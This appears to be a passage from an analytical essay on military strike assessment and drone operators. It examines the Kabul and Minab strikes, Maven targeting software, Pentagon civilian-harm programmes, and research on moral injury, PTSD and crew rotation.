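Much of the problem is that overhead images can miss civilian deaths. A collapsed roof hides the bodies under it, and relatives may bury the dead before anyone takes another picture. US doctrine includes a separate assessment of collateral damage, but an analyst who has only overhead images can honestly write "no civilian casualties observed" whether or not people were in the house. A better form would have the analyst take a few seconds to choose between "we had a way to see casualties and found none" and "we could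 not tell".

Damage assessments go mainly to commanders and their targeting staff. Whether the people who approved the strike and fired the weapon see them depends on the weapon and the unit. A drone crew often make the first assessment because their camera is still pointing at the target, and what they see can harm them. Sailors who launch a Tomahawk from hundreds of miles away don't see what it does. The officer who approved the strike may be working on another target by the second stage of assessment, and might well never hear about a death that someone confirms weeks later.

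### Kabul, August 2021

The mistaken drone strike in Kabul came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Surveillance crews followed one for about eight hours and saw its driver stop at a building they linked to Islamic State, collect a bag and load containers they took for explosives. When he pulled into a courtyard, a drone crew fired, killing ten people, seven of them children.

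American officials first said that a second explosion showed there had been explosives in the car. But in their early assessment, military analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead, according to documents that The New York Times obtained and described in 2023. The military admitted its mistake only on 17 September, a week after the newspaper's reporters had shown that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and had probably been carrying water.

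Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He concluded that they had interpreted what they saw to fit the threat they expected, and that people watching from different places had not shared everything they knew. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss this in real time. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no breach of the law of war. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing and better checks for civilians. In December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

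A reconstruction like Said's could teach an operator where to look next time. It could also make her feel too responsible, because a child who is obvious in a slow replay may have been nearly invisible live. The reviewer needs to tell her both that there was a child in the video and how hard the child was to see live.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the school from the compound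 since sometime between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Most estimates of the number of dead come from Iranian officials, and the figures differ. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 pupils had died, a figure that Stewart and Ali could not confirm in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. In late March Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported that at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media had given 168 as the number of children killed. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths. It also reported the doubts of Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, who said that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the claims and that the number of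 graves did not match.

In early April Minab's prosecutor gave a lower total of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's list is the easiest to check because it specifies who the victims were, and officials who only wanted to inflate the toll would have had little reason to lower it. However, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on The Atlantic, still gave a figure of more than 170 in November.

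American analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, according to a CNN investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Their work supported reports that the missiles were American. But these stages can miss a mistake in choosing the target. The military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so an analyst who checked only whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target would have found that they had.

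In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available evidence. CNN's sources said that this review almost always follows a notable strike, but that military leaders had not ordered one by early July. One source said it could not happen during the independent investigation, which a general from outside Central Command had begun in March. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted President Trump's claims and its director lost his job.

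The general's findings reached Central Command in April. Officials told CNN that the command had shared what the interviews revealed with only a few officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information. Some of the people involved in the strike gave interviews, so they must know about the investigation, but there is no public evidence that they have learned its findings.

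In September, officials who had worked on the investigation spoke to reporters and blamed outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts in the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The same month, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

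The Pentagon says it is still investigating the Iran school strike. In October, The Straits Times reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the United States had still not explained the strike.

### What is known about AI's part

The school's old classification went into Palantir's Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that preparing such lists used to take staff hours, and Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why they expected this.

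Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since software can work as designed while its users rely on a check it never makes. Someone familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies. The company responded quickly to the disaster, but nobody has published how many errors the feature misses.

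It is still unclear whether an algorithm ranked the school as a target or a person chose it from a list, and what the software showed about the age of the intelligence. The error predated the war plan by years. CNN also reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of speed, which would make the strike partly a failure to act on what people already knew.

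The secrecy affects older strikes too. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) recounts a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm labourers and tore off the right arm of a third man, Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review. The operators may therefore never have learned who was in the vehicle.

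In an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He finds that civilian harm increased afterward, and he finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against claims that AI had already made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The United States had loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year. It also still keeps secret which strikes used Maven's algorithms, so nobody outside the military can compare those strikes with the others.

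### The American system for returning lessons

After the Kabul strike and several critical studies, Austin ordered a plan to make the armed forces learn from such cases. The Department of Defense published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. Its central measure was a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the department described as a hub for analysis and learning. The plan also provided for a shared database of incidents, teams to assess reports of harm, and "red teams" trained to challenge a target's identification.

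In a report dated 13 May, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) examined the results. By February 2025 the Pentagon had set up the center, hired staff, issued policies and updated its doctrine. The office rates seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete in the main text, but six and five in an appendix. No objective was fully complete by the September 2025 deadline.

Some of the delays began under the administration that wrote the plan. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and its tracking data were unreliable. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring or training qualified people. The new database was due in October 2025, but user testing had found it unusable.

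In February 2025 the Army secretary and the acting head of policy each proposed closing the center or cutting it sharply. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024, the Army stopped paying for the database and red-team instructors, and the center lost its leaders and many of its staff. One combatant command had given up most of its civilian-harm work by March 2025. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and that no one on it reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

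The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that it was complying, because the center still had full-time staff, and rejected the call for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff said it already shared lessons and could not speed up its five-step process without making the lessons worse.

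The Intercept (2026) quotes a former head of harm assessments at the center who called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security raises concerns about the new inspector general's political independence, but says many of the findings match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Even the Pentagon acknowledges "recent restructuring", so the dispute is mostly about how harshly to describe the cuts.

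It is harder to say what harm the cuts did. A team that mapped the civilians around Minab might have noticed the school, but officials told the Los Angeles Times they were not sure it would have. The database was meant to hold reports of past harm, so it probably would not have relayed the analyst's 2019 warning. The plan also lacked a clear test of success. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. It recommended performance goals, but the Pentagon disagreed. The inspector general could therefore count how many actions had been completed but could not measure how many lives they had saved.

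### Do reviews change what people do?

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli gathered the best-known evidence on debriefs in 2013. They combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants, from military, medical and other settings. To count as a debrief, a discussion had to involve the participants actively, aim at improvement rather than judgement, cover specific events and draw on more than one source of information. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli measured the benefit as a standardised difference:

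$$d=\frac{\text{mean with debrief}-\text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with a debrief does better than about 75 per cent of people without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25 per cent. They probably mean a rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, so the figure should not be read as a quarter fewer mistakes. The average debrief lasted only 18 minutes, so one with ten people takes three hours of staff time in total.

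These results are encouraging for an armed force that wants better performance, but they come from teams that soon faced a similar task and could see how they had done. In a targeting cell, better performance might mean finding and hitting targets faster. Unless the debrief covers the people on the ground, a crew could become more efficient without thinking about them.

Christopher Warner and colleagues studied conduct towards civilians more directly. In the winter of 2007–08, leaders in a US infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq used film clips to start discussions of battlefield ethics. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

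The whole brigade received the training, so the study, published in The Lancet in 2011, had no comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from the decline in fighting in Iraq at the time, since the study also found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. Soldiers may also have given better answers because the training had just taught them what their leaders wanted to hear. Making the surveys anonymous reduced this problem but did not remove it. The soldiers discussed scenes from films rather than their own actions, so the study supports ethical discussion in general more than review after a strike.

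Neither study measured how responsible participants felt. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked at performance, while Warner and colleagues asked about conduct and attitudes. Researchers could measure felt responsibility in a simulation. All the crews would review their tactics after each strike, but only half would also learn what had happened to the people in the target building. Researchers could then compare how responsible the two groups felt and how well they told lawful targets from unlawful ones in the next round.

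### Bad luck and bad decisions

Telling operators about results can lead everyone to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants rated the same medical decision, made with the same information, as worse when the patient died.

Equally careful officers can get different results by chance. Suppose one carefully judged strike in 50 harms a civilian despite every reasonable check. If 100 equally careful officers each approve 50 such strikes, about 64 will have at least one strike that harms a civilian. An armed force that reviews only harmful strikes will question those 64 officers and learn nothing from the other 36. It will also miss the officer who approved a strike carelessly but, by luck, harmed no civilians.

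Reviewers can reduce this bias by rating the decision before they hear the result, as in the random reviews proposed for named sign-off. The operator should still learn the result afterwards, along with the reviewers' judgement of what she could have known. There is also a practical reason to review successes. In a 2005 study of Israeli soldiers on navigation exercises, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi found that those who discussed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who discussed only failures.

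### Speaking freely when someone may be punished

An after-action review depends on people admitting what they missed, and they have little reason to do so if it could end their careers. Before the ethics training in Iraq, almost two thirds of the soldiers were unwilling to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. People who assess damage may have similar fears, since the dismissal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, whatever the official grounds, gave the agency's analysts a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

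The US Air Force handles this problem differently after serious aircraft crashes, by convening two boards. One investigates safety and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. The other gathers evidence that the Air Force can release and use in legal proceedings. A similar division after a strike would let a crew talk openly about a child they had failed to notice, without protecting anyone who had knowingly attacked civilians. It would also weaken the argument that analysts had to wait for the Minab investigation to end.

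Survivors may reasonably object to promises of confidentiality, since the people who killed their relatives could speak freely while survivors were excluded. The armed force could publish the facts and lessons while protecting individual statements. It should also expect reports of harm to rise at first, and commanders who treat every rise as a failure will teach people to stop reporting. When Amy Edmondson compared hospital units in the 1990s, those with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses felt safer admitting them.

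### Feedback that comes too late

People learn best from results they can connect with what they did. The Minab findings reached Central Command more than a month after the strike and then stayed with a few officers. According to 72news.ru, American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war. A lesson about old satellite images could have helped with many of them, but only if it had reached the people approving targets at the time.

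An armed force could give operators a short notice within a day or two and a full account later. It might state only that the building appears to have been a school, that many people are dead and that the cause is not yet known. Early information can be wrong, so the notice's writers would have to separate what analysts had seen from what they suspected. The Kabul analysts reached a correct conclusion about the children in three hours. A quick notice would also let other crews check their targets for the same fault, which might save lives even if nobody felt more responsible.

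The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, according to the Straits Times. This would do little about this delay, because the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by keeping the investigation open. The report also might not reach the people who approved the target or launched the missiles.

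## Whether moral engagement injures operators: the evidence from drone crews

An officer who learns that her strike hit a school has to live with that knowledge. If the feedback works as intended, she will also feel that the deaths are partly hers, and that feeling may damage her health. The same worry applies to the other measures, and it rests on two premises:

1. The measures make operators feel more responsible for killing.
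2. Operators who feel more responsible for killing are more likely to suffer moral injury.

If both are true, the measures harm the people who use them.

There is little evidence that the measures make operators feel more responsible. Participants in the Brussels and delivery-drone experiments felt more responsible when they decided without an AI's advice or had more than one option, but nobody has shown a similar effect for typed names, audit logs or pauses. The criticism that typing a name is an empty ritual is also inconsistent with the criticism that it causes a crew's guilt. Even without making operators feel more responsible, some measures could harm them. Photographs of the children next door, or a report on who died, may distress an operator who already felt fully responsible.

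### What moral injury is and how researchers measure it

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term "moral injury" while treating American veterans of the Vietnam War, because post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not describe what was wrecking their lives. He defined it as a betrayal of what is right, by someone with legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. In 2009 Brett Litz and his colleagues widened the definition to cover the lasting effects of committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate a person's deepest moral beliefs.

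*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) gives both definitions and explains how moral injury differs from PTSD. People with PTSD typically have flashbacks, startle easily and stay alert for danger, while people with moral injury feel sorrow, shame and alienation. Both conditions can involve guilt and loss of trust, but a survey of PTSD does not measure moral injury. The distinction matters especially for drone crews, who are rarely in physical danger.

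*Moral injury research at a crossroads* (2026) criticises the field for shifting its focus from betrayal by authority, which Shay emphasised, to damage within the individual. If an armed force treats an operator's guilt as the whole problem, it can offer her therapy without correcting failures by those in authority, such as an out-of-date target list.

A common questionnaire, the Moral Injury Events Scale, has nine items about the respondent's own wrongs, other people's wrongs and betrayals. It mainly identifies events that violated the respondent's moral standards, so a high score does not establish lasting harm. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* separates exposure to such events from the symptoms that may follow. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Moral Distress and Moral Injury* reports that 5.9 per cent of US veterans had a moral injury. Among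 those who had been through a potentially injurious event, the figure was only 13.1 per cent.

### Whether injury belongs on the same scale as engagement

Devitt proposes a scale of felt responsibility that runs from too little (disengagement) to too much (moral injury), following Aristotle's view that a virtue lies between two vices. Devitt describes two ways in which working with AI can morally injure an operator. The operator can end up in a moral crumple zone, or can become an "extreme moral witness" who experiences her target's humanity intensely, feels emotionally connected to him, and finds that harming him on purpose challenges her moral beliefs.

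The duty to protect civilians can itself turn crew members into extreme moral witnesses. To find out who lives in a house, a crew may have to watch it for days, and they will see the target playing with his children as well as meeting his deputies. *The Distance Paradox*, an article on British crews of the Reaper, a large armed drone, discusses how watching people this closely can re-humanise them for the crew.

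Devitt's scale is a useful warning to designers who assume that more feeling is always better. But moral injury can occur without an excessive sense of responsibility. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a sensor operator, the crew member who works the camera, who had to watch a prisoner's beheading while "being powerless to do anything about it". He had no part in the killing and did not claim one, yet Litz's definition covers this kind of event. An operator who knowingly fires on a family may also suffer moral injury, even though her sense of responsibility would be accurate.

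A person can also be numb and injured at once. Signs of moral injury include withdrawing from other people and losing trust in them. Devitt mentions that operators may try to relieve this kind of strain by trusting automation too much, and possibly by giving up their sense of responsibility. Such an operator would be both disengaged and injured. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* notes that soldiers may often blame themselves and others, such as the military organisation, at the same time.

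It is also hard to say when a sense of responsibility is excessive. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel far worse than a passer-by, and would think less of him if he were indifferent. An operator whose missile kills a child whom nobody could have seen is in much the same position, and her remorse may be fitting even though she did nothing wrong.

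Two separate measures would avoid these problems. One would compare how responsible the operator feels with her actual part in the decision, and the other would record lasting harm. Researchers could then test whether operators who feel more and more responsible end up injured. Devitt's single scale cannot test this, because it defines injury as the extreme of feeling responsible.

### What the 6.15 per cent means

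The most quoted figure for drone crews is that 6.15 per cent have PTSD. Devitt takes it from another publication and applies it to pilots. It originally comes from an online survey of 715 US Air Force drone personnel, reported by Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*. Of those surveyed, 44 met the criteria on a self-report checklist, which is not the same as a diagnosis. Everyone in the sample had also been exposed to at least one traumatic event, so the rate for all drone personnel may well be lower.

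| Group | How researchers identified PTSD | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 715 Air Force drone personnel exposed to trauma | Online checklist | 6.15% |
| 1,084 Air Force drone operators, earlier survey | Self-report, older criteria | 4.3% |
| 2,856 Army drone operators | Diagnosis in medical records, 2012–14 | 3.26% |
| Other enlisted soldiers | Diagnosis in medical records, 2012–14 | 6.87% |
| 4,645 soldiers, 8–9 months after serving in Afghanistan | Survey questions | 11.8% |

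The methods differ too much for a strict ranking, but none of these figures suggests that drone crews suffer more PTSD than soldiers on the ground. The Army figures come from *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), which followed the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, drone operators had a 34 per cent lower risk of a diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 46).

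Doctors were also about a third less likely to screen drone operators for PTSD, which made cases easier to miss. Nelson and colleagues accounted for screening, and operators who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers. But Army drones are used mostly for reconnaissance, so many of these operators may never have taken part in a killing.

Operators can also suffer harm that PTSD rates don't measure. In one survey, 2.5 per cent of Air Force intelligence analysts who watched combat live had PTSD symptoms, compared with 2 per cent of colleagues in the same units who did other work. But the analysts had higher rates of psychological distress than those colleagues.

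### Dead bystanders, guilt and betrayal

In the survey by Chappelle and colleagues, crew members were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they had felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. This is the closest the crew studies come to supporting the claim that felt responsibility injures operators. But crew members who had seen enemy forces kill civilians were also at higher risk, though they had no part in those killings. The survey found only 44 cases, too few to estimate precisely how much either experience adds to the risk.

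In separate interviews with 74 Air Force drone crew members, those who had watched civilians die were 1.91 times as likely to report negative reactions (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Those who had watched unintended damage to property were 1.94 times as likely to report them. This suggests that a strike going wrong may trouble crews, as well as the deaths themselves. Familiarity with the target and high-definition video, the conditions most likely to create an extreme moral witness, had no significant effect, but with 74 people the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

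The most recent study, *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), measured moral injury directly. It surveyed about 370 drone personnel with the Moral Injury Events Scale and asked how often they had experienced 16 kinds of combat event remotely. Moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or gave people a sense of responsibility. The combat events were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support from leaders and colleagues was.

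These results fit the worry about felt responsibility, but they support it less strongly than they first appear to. Both questionnaires include questions about events, so someone who has seen many civilians die is likely to score high on both, even without lasting harm. The links were also especially strong for injury from witnessing, rather than from one's own acts. One would expect the opposite if operators' guilt over their own decisions were the main cause.

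Colon Rivera and colleagues found that support from leaders was related mainly to feelings of betrayal. Operators who trust their commanders may feel less betrayed after a bad strike, but feeling betrayed may also reduce their trust. *The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study*, a review of research on US veterans, reports that combat veterans who felt betrayed were more likely to have attempted suicide since deployment, while those who believed they had done wrong themselves were more likely to have current mental disorders and suicidal thoughts. Both results held after adjustment for combat exposure. These veterans were not drone crews, but the findings suggest that armed forces should take betrayal as seriously as guilt.

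### What the correlations cannot show

Drone crews reported their experiences and their symptoms in the same surveys. People who were already ill may have remembered more deaths and blamed themselves more for them. The PTSD checklist also includes a question about blaming oneself or someone else, so people who feel responsible may score higher because of that question.

Crews on the busiest missions probably see more deaths, sleep less and work longer hours. In the survey by Chappelle and colleagues, those who worked 51 hours a week or more were also more likely to meet the criteria. People badly hurt by the work may leave before anyone surveys them. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest this as one reason some of their results were hard to interpret.

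A larger problem is that bystanders' deaths and felt responsibility usually come together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare crew members who took part in the same strike but felt responsible to different degrees, such as a pilot who felt responsible for a child's death and a camera operator who did not. If those who felt responsible and those who did not became ill equally often, the feeling would not be the cause.

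Following people over time addresses some of these problems. In *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health*, Khan, Campbell-Sills and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,645 American soldiers before they went to Afghanistan and three times after they returned. Of these, 1,057 reported direct responsibility for someone's death, nearly always an enemy fighter's. Eight to nine months after their return, their odds of having PTSD were 1.42 times those of other soldiers (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.86), after adjustment for earlier mental illness and other combat stress. If 11 in 100 comparable soldiers who had not killed anyone had PTSD, about 15 in 100 of those who had killed someone would have it. Their odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.55 times as high (1.03 to 2.33).

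Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in PTSD at two to three months, and none at either survey in depression or difficulty functioning in daily life. They conclude that there is a critical period for preventing illness after soldiers come home. The evidence for a delayed effect is weak, because the odds ratio for PTSD was already 1.23 at the earlier survey and the confidence intervals from the two surveys overlap widely.

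This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but it concerns killing more than feeling responsible for it. A soldier who says she was directly responsible for a death may mean only that she fired the shot. The measures are supposed to change how an operator thinks about the killings she takes part in, not add to their number, and nobody has yet tested whether this change makes her ill.

The final draft of a US defence bill ordered the Pentagon to study how common PTSD, moral injury and burnout are among drone operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts*. Such a study would help most if researchers followed the same people for years and asked them, after particular strikes, how responsible they felt.

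### Fewer wrongful killings, fewer injuries

Moral engagement might protect operators by preventing the events that seem to hurt them most. *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (C4ISRNET, 2015) describes interviews about killing that Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo of the US Air Force conducted with drone crews. He found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation did not call for a strike or that it would cause too much collateral damage. If some of those strikes would have killed bystanders, the pilots also protected themselves by holding back.

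Campo doesn't say how many strikes crews did carry out, and nobody seems to have checked whether the 22 refusals were right. The figure does show that some operators use their own judgement about whether to strike. But refusing can also injure an operator. A pilot who holds fire and then watches the target kill someone may blame herself for not preventing it.

Even if engagement made operators more likely to be injured by a strike that kills bystanders, it could still protect crews overall by preventing enough of those strikes. As a rough calculation, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 strikes kill bystanders, and that each of those has a 10 per cent chance of leaving an operator with a moral injury, which makes two injuries. If engagement raised the chance to 15 per cent, it would have to prevent about seven of the 20 strikes to keep the number of injuries at two.

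If engagement added just a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury to each of the other 980 strikes, it would cause about one more injury. The effect of engagement on crews could therefore depend on how they cope with killings they believe were justified.

Some of the crew members Lee quotes cope by thinking of the people they protect. One says that he does not take life easily but feels secure in killing an insurgent because it may protect another allied soldier. He sounds engaged, since he acknowledges that he kills and can explain why. But if his confidence depends on the target being an insurgent, learning that he had killed a farmer could hurt him more than it would hurt someone who had never thought about the killing.

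### Responsibility without control

Alexander cites Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar, who argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury and is therefore an ethical duty. If they are right, giving operators fewer decisions to make will also reduce their suffering.

Alexander, an American naval officer, replies that the operator of an autonomous weapon may still feel responsible for what it does. He compares her to the commander of an infantry company, who cannot control each Marine once the company has deployed but still feels morally responsible if one of them commits a crime. The operator could be worse off than the commander, since she may be unable to question the machine or understand why it fired. Alexander presents this as a theoretical argument and has no data on operators.

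Research on other jobs supports this. Devitt cites occupational safety research in which demanding jobs put more strain on workers who had little control over them, and letting workers control the timing and order of their tasks reduced that strain. The sensor operator who watched the beheading complained mainly of his powerlessness. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on people who supervise drone swarms, warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting the system or dissenting from it.

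No crew study has compared operators who felt equally responsible but had different amounts of control. Until one does, the safest conclusion is that measures to increase operators' feeling of responsibility should come with the time, information and authority to act on it.

### How much distress an operator may have to bear

Even if engagement does injure some operators, it might still be justified, because the people under attack could lose their lives. Soldiers already face a similar question about physical danger. Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some extra risk to avoid killing civilians. But in 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that a state fighting terrorists should put its own soldiers' lives before those of civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control.

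Walzer's argument extends to distress. If a soldier should risk being shot to find out who is in a house, a drone operator can be expected to look at the family inside. Someone who agrees with Kasher and Yadlin could still accept this, since distress is usually a smaller sacrifice than death. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of Campo's research, about 74 per cent of pilots reported an emotional reaction to their first drone strike. Rates of PTSD are much lower, which suggests that most people who react this way do not become ill.

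Devitt thinks that soldiers should be morally engaged but, as far as possible, not injured. A soldier who kills out of professional duty does not deserve to suffer as a murderer might, and a nation should not expose its personnel to a higher risk of trauma and suicide than necessary. Devitt leaves each nation to decide how intensely its operators should experience their targets' humanity, and asks only that it choose a standard and design its equipment to match. But this gives the people under attack no say, and a military could meet Devitt's requirement by deciding that its crews should feel almost nothing and building screens that achieve this.

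At the other extreme, Devitt expects absolute pacifists to want soldiers to directly and intensely feel any harm they do. Suffering after a strike protects people only if it changes what someone does next. The crew who watched the strike would also suffer far more than the superiors who wrote the criteria for it.

Enemark (2019), in *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury*, instead argues that the risk of moral injury to operators is another reason to restrain the use of drones. Governments often justify drones as a way to keep their own people out of danger, and that justification is weaker if operators risk moral injury. A defender of drones could reply that the alternative may be to send soldiers, who would face physical danger and, on the figures above, perhaps more PTSD, but this reply doesn't apply when the alternative is not to attack.

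How far operators are shielded from distressing material should also depend on when they would see it and what it is for. An officer about to approve a strike needs to know that children are in the house to judge whether the strike is lawful, so she cannot reasonably ask to be spared that fact. Somebody has to examine footage of the children's bodies the next day so that the force can learn what went wrong, but the officer may not need to watch all of it herself. Limits on exposure could spare her some of it without hiding what she did.

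Consent also matters and requires warning, so an armed force that wants engaged operators should tell recruits about the risk before they volunteer. Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator whom Enemark quotes, called his experience soul-crushing and said, "I was never prepared to take a life." The force should also keep checking operators for signs of illness long after the strike. Among the soldiers whom Khan and colleagues followed, 7.7 per cent had PTSD two to three months after coming home and 11.8 per cent had it six months later, so a single early check-up would have missed many of them.

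## Rotation and limits on exposure

Check-ups find operators who are already ill, but an armed force can also try to prevent harm by limiting how long people do this work and how much of it they see. Limiting time is usually called rotation, a term that covers three measures. Commanders can shorten each watch to keep operators attentive. They can move people between strike missions and other duties, such as training, in the hope that killing will not become routine. Or they can give crews longer breaks between periods of combat duty, mainly to protect their health. A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. A crew that changes places every half-hour, for example, might stay alert all night and still be exhausted by the end of the year.

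### Shorter watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not fall. Devitt argues that, given decades of such research, organisations should expect attention to wander and plan for it.

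Evidence from drone crews points the same way, although live video is less dull than a pointer on a dial and crew members can talk to each other. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) cites a field study that linked fatigue from a single shift to worse mood, alertness, thinking and flying among Predator crews. It also cites a small study of US Army drone crews, who reacted more slowly at night and were worse at detecting and recognising targets. Shorter watches would help with fading attention, but they would do little for an operator whose body clock is set for sleep at four in the morning.

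Drone crews are easier to change than the crews of other aircraft, because a new crew can take over in mid-flight. In 2005 a Pentagon planning document claimed that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance", since commanders could change crews at whatever interval best suited human attention.

Frequent rotation takes more people. Three people on eight-hour shifts can watch one camera around the clock. If each can watch for only half of every hour, the force needs six, although those off watch could write reports. The number of handovers would also rise from three a day to 48, and operators could lose track of the right vehicle in traffic during any of them. That risk may be acceptable during quiet surveillance, but not in the last minutes before a strike.

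A supervisor could instead relieve operators when they need it. Longo describes interfaces for drone swarms that estimate an operator's mental state, for example from her brain activity, and reallocate tasks when her workload is high. A supervisor could use the same measurements to decide when to send a replacement. Giving her tasks to software would be cheaper, but the software could take over part of a decision just when it became difficult.

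### What the US Air Force changed

In 2005 a survey found that the crews of a Predator squadron were significantly more fatigued and burnt out than the crews of E-3 radar aircraft. The squadron's pilots worked five days, had one off, worked another five and had three off. They switched between day, evening and night shifts every week. The squadron then adopted a schedule of six days on and three off, and pilots changed shifts every month.

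A year later, Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed 66 of its pilots and sensor operators and found the results "essentially unchanged". Nearly half met a diagnostic threshold for sleepiness at which doctors would expect their work and safety to suffer. The survey had no comparison squadron, so fatigue might have become worse if the old schedule had continued.

The reform was also small. Pilots had worked ten days in every 14 and now worked six in every nine, which cut their working days in a 30-day month from about 21 to 20. The squadron did not adopt all the recommended practices, partly because it had too few people and partly because crews preferred other arrangements. Tvaryanas and colleagues modelled several alternative schedules and found none that would work better. They concluded that the main problem was a lack of staff, which left crews without enough time to recover.

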